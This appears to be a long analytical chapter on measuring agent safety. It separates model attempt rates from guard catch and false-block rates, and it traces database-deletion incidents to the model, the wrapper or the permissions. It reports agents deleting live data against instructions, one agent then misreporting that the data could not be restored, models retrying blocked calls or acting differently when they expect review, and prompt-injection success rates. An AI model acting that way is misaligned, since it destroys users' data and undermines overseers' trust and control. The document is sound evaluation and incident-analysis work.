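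Each position addresses a legitimate question, but neither produces a score for the model alone. A claim that one model outperforms another is better supported if it holds in several wrappers, including ones that neither model's developer built. If the ranking changes between wrappers, the tester should publish the separate scores, because an average would hide the information a user needs to choose.

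A full grid can be expensive, but comparing two complete systems takes only two more combinations. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 in Codex with DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own wrapper. On VitaBench, a test of customer services such as deliveries and travel bookings, the DeepSeek system led by 7.6 points (95% interval 4.2 to 10.9). Both systems completed every run validly, so crashes can't explain the difference. The lead could come from a better model, a better wrapper or a good match between the two. Running each model in the other's wrapper would begin to separate these explanations.

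## Testing safety when a guard can block the act

Testers can also run each model with each wrapper in safety tests, but the outcome alone is even less informative there, because a guard is meant to keep the model's bad proposals from having any effect. A safety test therefore has to report what the model attempted separately from what the system executed.

### Rates for the model, the guard and the system

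Suppose a tester gives two agents the same 1,000 cases, each with an opportunity to delete customer records that the agent must keep. Model A runs behind a guard. It attempts the deletion in 50 cases, and the guard stops 48 of those attempts. In the other 950 cases, A does nothing forbidden, but the guard wrongly blocks a permitted action in 20. A completes 850 of these 950 cases. Model B has no guard. It attempts the deletion in 5 cases and completes 900 of the other 995.

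| Rate | Describes | A, with a guard | B, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Model | 50 / 1,000 = 5.0% | 5 / 1,000 = 0.5% |
| Catch rate | Guard | 48 / 50 = 96% | none |
| False-block rate | Guard | 20 / 950 = 2.1% | none |
| Execution rate | System | 2 / 1,000 = 0.2% | 5 / 1,000 = 0.5% |
| Task success in harmless cases | System | 850 / 950 = 89.5% | 900 / 995 = 90.5% |

A's system executes fewer forbidden deletions, although A is ten times as likely to attempt one. A company that will always run the guard has reason to choose A's system, while a developer who plans to use the model in other software should prefer B. Task success can also be misleading. If 15 of the 20 false blocks made A fail a task it would otherwise have finished, A would have completed 865 of 950 tasks (91.1%) without the guard, more than B.

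The execution rate follows from two of the other rates:

$$\text{execution rate} = \text{attempt rate} \times (1 - \text{catch rate}) = 5\% \times 0.04 = 0.2\%$$

A's system therefore executes fewer deletions than B only while the guard catches more than 90% of attempts. Fifty attempts are too few to be sure that it does, since the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 86% to 99.5%. Chance could easily explain the difference between two executions and five, but not the difference between 50 attempts and 5.

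Putting B behind the same guard would reduce its execution rate to 0.02% if the guard caught the same share of B's attempts. But the guard might catch a smaller share, because a model that rarely attempts a deletion may do so in ways the guard's developer did not expect. The catch rate would also be hard to measure, since B would make only five attempts per 1,000 cases.

False blocks matter more as models improve. Of the guard's 68 blocks in this test, 48 (71%) were correct. If A attempted a forbidden deletion in only one case per 1,000, and the guard's catch rate and false-block rate stayed the same, it would make about 21 false blocks for each correct one. Nearly all its blocks would then obstruct ordinary work.

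### LeanGuard on customer-service tasks

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured several of these quantities for one guard, using 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench and five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They took the part of each company's policy that software can enforce and wrote it as rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The retail rules, for instance, require that the customer owns the order and has confirmed the change.

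LeanGuard checks every proposed call against these rules, the current database and the history of the run. If it lacks information that a rule needs, it blocks the call. The researchers proved that the checking program applies the rules correctly, but no one can prove that the rules match a policy written in English.

Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with bare refusals and once with explained refusals, for 1,390 runs per condition. A bare refusal contained only a notice that the call had not run. An explained refusal also included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

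| | No guard | Bare refusals | Explained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | at least 33, in 28 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that a language-model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions among them | none | 620 | 526 |

The zeros are guaranteed because Sankar and colleagues define a forbidden call as one that LeanGuard's rules deny, and LeanGuard does not execute such calls. They confirm that the software works as designed, but not that the agents followed the companies' policies. The 33 is a minimum because the researchers could not check from the records whether a customer had consented.

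Judged by the same rules, 2.0% of runs without a guard executed a forbidden call, compared with 1.6% of runs with the ToolSafe guard and 2.6% with the Progent guard. Chance could explain both differences from the unguarded rate. The comparison also favours LeanGuard, because ToolSafe and Progent were not enforcing LeanGuard's rules.

The judge is a more independent measure because it compared each run with the whole written policy. Some of its flags concerned rules that LeanGuard lacks, such as when to transfer a customer to a human. Others were mistakes. It flagged 18 activations of phone roaming because it did not have the record that the customer was abroad. The judge was also the largest of the five tested models, so it graded some of its own runs.

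With explained refusals, task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.21). That average combines a loss of 7.9 points on retail tasks with gains of about 2.5 points on airline and telecom tasks. In a separate test of the 4-billion-parameter model with four runs per task, the guard also reduced success most on retail tasks, from 86.9% to 75.0%. With unexplained refusals, the overall loss of 3.8 points is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). The evidence that explanations improve task success is weaker (p = 0.13).

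Sankar and colleagues do not report a false-block rate, but their counts imply a minimum. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across the two guarded conditions. Of these, 164 broke only rules that the researchers had made stricter than the company's policy, and 72 ran into faults in the software that connects LeanGuard to the benchmark. At least 236 of the stopped calls, about 14%, therefore did not violate the policy that the rules were meant to express.

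LeanGuard reduced success on harmless tasks much more on DTap, a benchmark of attacks that use malicious instructions to misdirect an agent. Success on these tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents permission to read data but not to change it. LeanGuard also cut the success rate of direct attacks, which appear in the user's own request, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in other text, such as tool results, from 22.3% to 3.8%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, success on them stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

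These rates exclude runs without a verdict, about 10% of the unguarded runs and 14% of the guarded ones. The attack still succeeded in 289 guarded runs, although LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed data in any of them. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. The execution rate for forbidden calls would therefore be zero across these runs.

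### Why a guard changes the number of attempts

An unguarded agent that deletes a set of records has nothing left to delete, but if a guard refuses the call, the records are still there and the model may try again. On τ²-bench, 30% of refusals without an explanation led to the same call again, compared with 22% of refusals with one.

The number of calls depends on both the model's tendency to attempt something forbidden and how persistently it retries. Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls by 27%, but the number of different blocked actions by only 15%. To measure an attempt rate, testers should count each case once, however often the model tries, and report repeated calls separately.

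Repetition also affects how often an imperfect guard fails. Suppose the 96% catch rate applies to each call, and model A tries five times in each of its 50 cases. If the guard's errors are independent, the chance that at least one call gets through is

$$1 - 0.96^5 = 18\%$$

The system would then execute a forbidden deletion in about nine cases instead of two. A guard made of fixed rules makes the same decision about the same call in the same state, so the model can't get past it by repeating a blocked call exactly, though it might by rewording the call or using a different tool.

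A guard sometimes blocks a call that would be acceptable later. When refusals included an explanation, agents later executed 48 of the blocked actions after meeting the missing requirement, for example by getting the customer's confirmation, compared with 34 when refusals gave no explanation. In these cases the original call was premature, and testers have to decide in advance whether such calls count as attempts.

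One way to avoid the effect of refusals is to count only what happens before the first one. On DTap, Sankar and colleagues started guarded and unguarded runs from the same state and had the model always choose its most probable token. In 82.8% of pairs, the two runs were identical up to the first call that LeanGuard would stop. Among these pairs, such a call occurred in 72.6% of the runs with an attack and 76.2% of the harmless runs. Because the guard was also stopping ordinary work, the number of blocks did not measure how often an attack had misled the model.

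A model may also behave differently before any action is refused if it expects somebody to check what it does. Developers now test for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model respects automatic review and on "metagaming" in evaluations. Anthropic's latest card has a section on awareness of graders, according to the contents listed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

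A tester can separate the effect of expecting a guard from the effect of the guard itself by running the same cases in a sandbox under four conditions, with the guard on or off and with the prompt mentioning a guard or not. If a model attempts 50 deletions with no guard and no mention, but 20 when the prompt mentions a guard that is switched off, the mention alone prevented 30 attempts. This method can't correct for a model that recognises the exercise as a test, because the model would recognise it in all four conditions.

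### Guards that steer the model

Some guards influence the agent's next proposal much more strongly than a refusal with an explanation does. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) converts a company's manual into formal rules about the order of tool calls and their permitted arguments. When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the relevant rule and writes out a call that the rules allow. For example, if a model tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR supplies the call that checks the distance. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is missing.

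A second version of MENTOR changes the model's token probabilities while the model is writing a call. It sets the probability of tokens that can lead only to a forbidden tool to zero, adds a bonus to tokens that advance the task, and rescales the result. Suppose each call were a single token, the manual required archiving, and the bonus were 0.5:

| Call | Model's probability | After the bonus and mask | After rescaling |
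|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Ask the user | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

As with ordinary masking, the model's rate of attempted deletions falls to zero even though its weights stay the same. Here, the bonus would also cause most proposals to archive. To measure the model's own tendency, a tester has to save the probabilities from before the change or run the model without the guard.

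Anand and colleagues report the probability that all five runs of a task complete it and comply with the manual. On one set of business tasks, MENTOR's written advice raised this probability from 62% to 77% for GPT-5.4 mini. On a set of banking tasks, it raised the probability from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1, a much older model. Llama could evidently carry out the steps once MENTOR had identified them, so the 76% reflects the combined performance of the model and the guard, which supplied much of the procedure. A run also counts as a failure whether it breaks a rule or doesn't finish the task, so a higher score does not show that the model attempted fewer forbidden calls.

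The researchers left another benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its scoring program ignores the arguments of tool calls. A safety test with that fault would treat deleting customers who last ordered before 2019 as the same action as deleting those who last ordered before 2024.

### Estimating what a blocked action would have done

A guard's developer may want to present every block as a prevented harm, but many blocked calls would have had no effect. Sankar and colleagues applied their rules to the unguarded τ²-bench runs, where the outcome of each call is known:

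| Why the rules forbid the call | Calls | Executed and changed data |
|---|---|---|
| The tool or its arguments are invalid | 312 | 0 |
| The current state does not allow it | 36 | 14 |
| An earlier step is missing | 187 | 17 |
| The agent lacks authority | 13 | 0 |
| The policy prohibits it | 40 | 3 |

A call can appear in more than one row, and the last column covers 33 different calls. The other calls failed or did not change the database, but some may still have done harm, for example by reading another customer's record.

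If the guard was on during the test, the tester can run each blocked call on a copy of the database. Suppose 30 of model A's 48 blocked deletions remove records from the copy, 12 fail with an error and 6 match no records. The guard then prevented 30 immediate deletions. Those 30 and the two that got through suggest an execution rate of 3.2% without the guard, not the 5% the attempt rate implies.

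Running a blocked call in a copy of the system can overstate or understate the harm it would have done. The copy may be out of date, or lack a permission check that would have stopped the call in the real system. It usually can't reproduce an outside service, so whether a refund appears to succeed may depend on a made-up reply from a simulated payment company. Running the call alone also shows only its immediate effect. If a deletion had failed, the model might have tried another way to delete the records, and if it had succeeded, the model might have corrected the mistake by restoring them. To include these later steps, the tester has to let the agent continue in the copy and repeat the run several times.

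*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of trial into the guard. The agent controls a simulated power grid that starts with overloaded lines and needs several actions to repair. SiLR tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulator and gives one of three verdicts: the grid is fully repaired, the action is safe progress, or the action fails. Safe progress means that no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than a small tolerance. After a failure, the model can propose again, up to three times per step.

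| What the guard admits | Repaired grids, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Everything (no guard) | 1 |
| Only actions that complete the repair | 0 |
| Actions that do not raise the total overload by more than 5% | 9 |
| Actions that overload no new line | 20 |
| Repairs and safe progress, as SiLR defines them | 21 |

The guard that required a complete repair blocked every harmful action but also every useful first step, so it would look perfect if judged by execution rate alone. Judging actions by total overload can hide harm to a single line. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 even though the overload on one line nearly doubles. SiLR rejects that action.

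Every row used Qwen3-14B, so the differences between rows come from the guards. But the model still had to propose each action that led to a repair. With other models, SiLR succeeded in between 10 and 15 of 15 runs on simulated building batteries, depending on the model.

Zhou and colleagues also listed 42,410 unsafe actions in states where both line loads and voltages were out of bounds. SiLR admitted none, while the guard that checks only for new violations admitted 63.2%. These percentages don't predict how often a guard would fail in use, because a model may propose some of the listed actions often and others never.

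SiLR's guarantee requires the copy to respond exactly as the real system does. This was true in the experiments, where the "real" grid was the same deterministic simulator. An operator of an actual grid would also need to know how wrong the simulator's predictions can be.

Developers sometimes estimate what an absent guard would have done. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of a test procedure when an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face occurred. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Replaying recorded actions through a guard can show which one it would have stopped first. The actions after that one are weaker evidence, because the model would have taken them only if the stopped action had succeeded.

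### Results with and without safeguards in system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer reports tests of a model, often at its release. In these cards, "safeguards" can refer to several components. OpenAI describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers running around it, and detection of misuse afterwards. Trained refusals lower the attempt rate, and classifiers that block an action lower the execution rate. Detection afterwards can't undo an act that has already taken effect. OpenAI also runs a monitor that can pause or end an agent's activity if it starts making destructive changes nobody requested, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains.

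An outside test of OpenAI's newest flagship model shows why these layers need separate results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the model, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. An early version of that variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so testing only the production system would have given the same perfect result before and after the correction.

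OpenAI's own comparison of two earlier models is harder to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The 48% describes the model alone in its test environment, but OpenAI does not say in this comparison whether Astra's safeguards were also off. If they were on, the 0% describes the model and its safeguards together, and the two figures should not be compared as measures of the models.

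Anthropic published clearer figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced. It tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the agent while it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 tries, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 tries failed even without safeguards.

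The 78.6% measures the model in that interface, and the 57.1% measures the model and safeguards together. If the two tests used the same cases, the safeguards prevented about 27% of the breaches that would otherwise have occurred within 200 tries. These figures also show why a rate per try can't be converted into a rate per case. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance of causing a breach, almost every case would be breached within 200 tries, so some cases must be much more resistant than others.

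Anthropic's current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A difference between their results on the same test would therefore measure the effect of those safeguards. A result for Mythos is closer to the model's own behaviour, but Mythos still has safeguards, though more permissive ones, as Mowshowitz points out.

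Several published figures for the earlier Fable 5 describe only its guard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards, which pass some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This intervention rate includes some harmless requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier later blocked one known method of getting around the restrictions in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks other methods or how often it blocks harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. Biology results from before and after that change therefore come from different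 systems with the same name.

Two systems may get the same safety score because of different components. Reco, a security company, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and found nearly identical scores. Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time, while Opus did so 1% of the time and usually explained its refusals. Reco describes the empty responses as Fable's main defence. But a tester who sees only an empty response can't tell whether the model wrote nothing or a classifier removed what it wrote.

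The same safeguards lower scores on tests of ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards intervened, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% when safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards affected about 15% of the tasks. The 22.8% is the closest to a score for the model, but it covers only the tasks that the safeguards did not divert, which may be easier or harder than the rest. The 22.0% measures what a user would have received from the two models and the guard together.

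## Tracing an incident to the model, the wrapper or the people who set them up

Unlike a tester, who can run the same case with a guard on and then off, an investigator usually has a single run that has already done damage, and must work out what would have happened if the model, the wrapper or the permissions had been different.

Suppose the company with the old customer records finds that everyone who last ordered between 2019 and 2023 is missing from its database. Its retention policy allows it to delete only customers who last ordered before 2019. The company should first check whether the records are really gone, and whether something other than the agent, such as a nightly clean-up job, removed them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming an agent, because an error in either can look like a model failure.

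### Rebuilding the sequence

If the agent did delete the records, the investigator puts the events in order, using the wrapper's log and data from other systems, such as the database's log.

| When | Event |
|---|---|
| March | An engineer gives the agent a database account that can delete records |
| 6 May, 14:01:50 | A user asks the agent to clear out old customer records |
| 14:01:52 | The wrapper shortens a long prompt and cuts out the retention policy |
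| 14:02:05 | The model proposes `delete_records(last_order_before="2024-01-01")` |
| 14:02:06 | Two guards examine the call, and both pass it |
| 14:02:11 | The database deletes the records |

The list starts in March because people made some of the relevant choices long before the run. An investigator who started with the model's call would probably end up blaming the model.

The investigator next looks for the first departure from what somebody had authorised, using the user's request, the retention policy and the permissions that the company meant to grant. In this run, the model's call was the first violation of the retention policy, but the first departure came 13 seconds earlier, when the wrapper cut the policy from the prompt. The wrapper should have included it in every prompt. If the company had told the engineer to give the agent read-only access, the first departure was in March,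 when the engineer gave it broader access.

An early departure may not have affected the outcome. If the model would have chosen 2024 even with the policy in its prompt, cutting the policy was a fault in the wrapper but did not cause the deletion.

### Testing what would have happened otherwise

The usual test of causation, in law and in ordinary reasoning, is the "but for" test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Sometimes reading the code is enough to apply the test. For example, if the call had not had permission to delete, the database would have rejected it whatever the model wrote.

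Whether the policy would have changed the model's proposal is harder to establish, because the model's output is partly random. Suppose the investigator sends the recorded prompt to the same version of the model 20 times, and it proposes the 2024 date 16 times. With the policy restored, it does so once in 20. Per 100 runs, that is 80 bad proposals without the policy and 5 with it, so at most 5 of the 80 would have happened anyway. The chance that the policy would have prevented this particular proposal is therefore at least

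$$\frac{0.80-0.05}{0.80} = 94\%$$

Twenty samples are too few to fix either rate precisely, but the difference is large enough to make the cut a likely cause.

An investigator who asks what would have happened with a different model has to specify which model. Suppose a newer model always asks the user to confirm the date. Knowing this would help a company decide what to buy, but it doesn't show that the old model did worse than the company had reason to expect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes changing the agent, the wrapper or the environment in a controlled way and checking whether the failure still occurs. If the same kind of failure persists with new prompts and better models, the design of the system is probably at fault.

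### Replaying from the middle of a run

Resending one prompt tests only one proposal. To find out how the rest of the run would have gone, the investigator has to restore the whole system to an earlier moment, change one thing and let the agent continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that any claim that something in an agent's history caused its failure needs such a test, or an estimate that such tests have validated.

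Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that a restored system can differ from the original without anyone noticing. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Five copies restored from each snapshot always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When they saved that position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

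An investigator should compare a replay with the original run before changing anything, because agreement between replays is little evidence that they match the original. The comparison should cover the steps as well as the final scores, which agreed in every state even when the steps did not. None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed comes with a report of how closely its replays matched the original.

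A replay may also succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026) correct for this with a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They restore a failed run to an earlier step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the original action and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. When they picked the step at random and kept the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, although all of these runs had originally failed. Without the placebo, an investigator could mistake these successes for the effect of a correction.

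The investigator also has to keep the history and the database consistent. If they remove the bad deletion from the model's history but leave the records deleted, they create a situation that could never have occurred. They have to start the replay before the deletion to measure its full effect on what followed.

### Two guards and the limits of "but for"

In the example, two guards wrongly passed the same call. Whether each mistake was a "but for" cause depends on how the wrapper combined the guards' outputs. Let $P$ be 1 if the model proposed the deletion, $G_1$ be 1 if the first guard passed it, $G_2$ be 1 if the second guard passed it, and $E$ be 1 if the deletion ran.

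A cautious wrapper runs the call only if both guards pass it:

$$E = P \times G_1 \times G_2$$

Changing any one of the three to 0 would have prevented the deletion, so the proposal and both mistakes were causes.

A developer who is worried about false blocks might instead let one pass be enough:

$$E = P \times \max(G_1, G_2)$$

If only one guard had objected, the other's pass would still have let the call through. By the "but for" test, then, neither guard's mistake caused the deletion and only the model is to blame, even though both guards failed at their only job.

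Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation handles such cases. It uses equations like the two above, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews it. Slightly simplified, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables in which the outcome depends on the event, so that it still happens with the event and would not happen without it.
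3. No part of the event is superfluous.

The full definition also limits which settings count, to exclude spurious causes. For guard 1, the relevant setting is one where guard 2 objects. The call then runs if guard 1 passes it and not otherwise, so guard 1's mistake was an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so was guard 2's. The test that Porter and colleagues suggest gives the same answer, because the proposal and one guard's pass are together enough for the deletion, but the proposal alone is not.

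Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no definition into a degree. If $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event, then the event's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is 0 if the event was not a cause. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, the result depends on each winning vote, so each voter's degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so the degree is 1/6.

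For the deletion, the degrees are:

| Event | Both guards must pass the call | One pass is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model's proposal | 1 | 1 |
| Guard 1's mistake | 1 | 1/2 |
| Guard 2's mistake | 1 | 1/2 |

These degrees are not shares of a total, so a court could not use them to divide damages. They can also fall without the system becoming any safer. If the company added a third guard that passed the same call, each guard's degree under the lenient rule would drop to 1/3.

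Somebody also chose the lenient rule. Changing the rule alone would not have prevented the deletion, because both guards passed the call. But if one guard had rejected it, the stricter rule would have stopped the deletion, so the choice of rule also has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew. Suppose the engineer who installed guard 1 believed that guard 2 would stop 90% of such calls. If the model proposes the deletion and guard 1 passes it, the engineer's degree of blame is:

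$$\text{both must pass: } 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$$

$$\text{one pass is enough: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac12 = 0.95$$

Guard 2 would usually have prevented the harm under the strict rule, but under the lenient rule its flagging the call would have changed nothing, so the engineer's reliance on it was no excuse. The 90% must also hold for calls that guard 1 misses. If both guards use the same model, they probably miss the same calls, and the engineer had less reason to rely on guard 2.

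All these results depend on what the investigator includes in the equations. A variable for "the database was working" would also get a degree of 1. Halpern reviews a refinement that considers how normal an event is, which is one way to set aside the working database and focus on the guards.

### What the public record settles in real incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent deleted data from his live database anyway. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

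The first known departure from instructions was the agent's database command during the freeze. The wrapper ran it, apparently because the freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. If test and live data had been in separate databases, the same command would have damaged only test data, so the command and the shared database were both "but for" causes of the damage to live data. Masad's remedies changed the wrapper and the permissions, so he in effect accepted that the company should not have relied on the model to obey.

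The public record doesn't show whether the wrapper was still sending the freeze instruction to the model when the model wrote the command. In messages that Lemkin published, the agent said it had "panicked". A model produces such an explanation afterwards from the conversation so far, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the model wrote the command.

Amazon disputed the cause of a second incident. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had suffered an interruption two months earlier after Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the interruption affected one service in one region, and that Kiro asks for authorisation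 by default. Afterwards it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts are compatible. If the environment disappeared because Kiro proposed deleting it and the role allowed the deletion, then the proposal and the permission were both "but for" causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. Amazon's comparison with other tools is a separate claim about how likely another tool or a person would have been to propose the same deletion. Publishing Kiro's instructions, its proposed command and any approval by the engineer would help settle that claim. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service, so it had an interest in the answer, while the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

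Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. The headline quotes the agent as saying "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The article's summary instead focuses on the danger of unrestricted permissions, and adds that backups saved only part of the data. An investigator can't decide between these explanations from the agent's confession. They would need to know how the prompt identified the database, because a wrapper that gave both databases similar names would be partly responsible for the confusion.

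Reports of an incident sometimes name the wrong company. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) covers an incident in which the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The article's summary states that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anysphere developed Cursor, which can run models from several suppliers. The mistake conflates the maker of the wrapper with a maker of models, which an investigation has to separate.

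Nine seconds also leaves a person little time to intervene. In another case, Claude Code allegedly erased 48,000 files in 103 seconds, about 466 per second, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that speed, only a guard or permission that somebody set up beforehand is likely to limit the damage.

Broad permissions come up repeatedly in these reports. In another case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished season of a television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. An agent can delete only what it can reach, so access is a "but for" cause of every such deletion. Finding broad access in every case therefore does not show that these companies were more careless than others. Showing that would require comparing them with companies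 whose agents had similar access and caused no harm.

### When the wrapper changes and the model does not

An agent can also get worse after an update that doesn't change the model. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that users often blame the model anyway. To isolate the wrapper's effect, they ran one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, in 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in total.

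The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant trend over time. Their cost did rise. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, and the latest used about 668,000. Two updates show how suddenly an agent's behaviour can change:

| Release | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1.4 | 26.0% | 216,600 | 7.28 |
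| v0.1.5, one day later | 26.0% | 329,900 | 10.59 |
| v0.2.3 | 26.0% | 259,000 | 9.19 |
| v0.3.0 | 33.0% | 599,600 | 10.59 |

In v0.1.5, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how tool results reach the model. The changes passed every automated test because the tests checked whether the code worked, but not how the agent behaved with it.

The evidence about cost is strong, since only the wrapper changed, but the evidence about success is weaker because some of the variation is chance. The two runs of a task disagreed 12.3% of the time, which implies that chance alone gives a release's score a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The best and worst of 35 identical releases would then typically differ by about 10 points. The actual range was 16 points, so some differences between releases are probably real, but a gap of a few points between two releases is weak evidence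 of a real difference. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also left out one release in which a bug severely restricted the available tools, so the study understates how much damage a bad update can do.

Researchers found that releases which changed how the wrapper connected to the model or managed its context were most often associated with worse results. This is only a correlation, because each release contained many changes. To find which change was responsible, a developer would have to reverse them one at a time.

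Anthropic described a regression like this in April 2026, after users had complained that Claude was getting worse. It traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly removed the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new instruction to write less, which harmed coding quality. Anthropic reported no effect on developers who queried the model directly through its API. This supports the company's diagnosis, because those developers used the same models without the changed wrapper.

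### Automatic attribution

Researchers are trying to automate the investigation of failed runs because examining every one by hand would take too long. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. A program must identify, from the record of a run, the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best methods initially found the decisive step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

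More recent methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map how each step draws on information from earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. Depending on the language model, DeFA identified the right step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the 184 runs in Who&When, and the right agent in 68.5% to 72.3%. On a sample from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it identified the right step in 76.3% to 80.3% of runs.

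The newer benchmark is easier in a way that may not carry over to real failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's designers took successful runs, planted one error in each and kept those that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but a planted error may be recognisable by its wording. Xu and Gao tested this in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) with a simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning without the rest of the run. It found the planted error in 100% of runs from one agent system and 95.2% from another. Language models fine-tuned on labels from the first system scored almost as well, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

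Other failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to look for an action after which success was no longer possible. They found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped while the task was still achievable. Benchmarks still require a label for such runs, and it tends to be near the end, so a rule that always names the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined.

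Who&When also has a more basic limitation, which is that it can attribute failures only to agents and steps, not to the wrapper. A method with the same limitation blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures in a sample where most had another cause.

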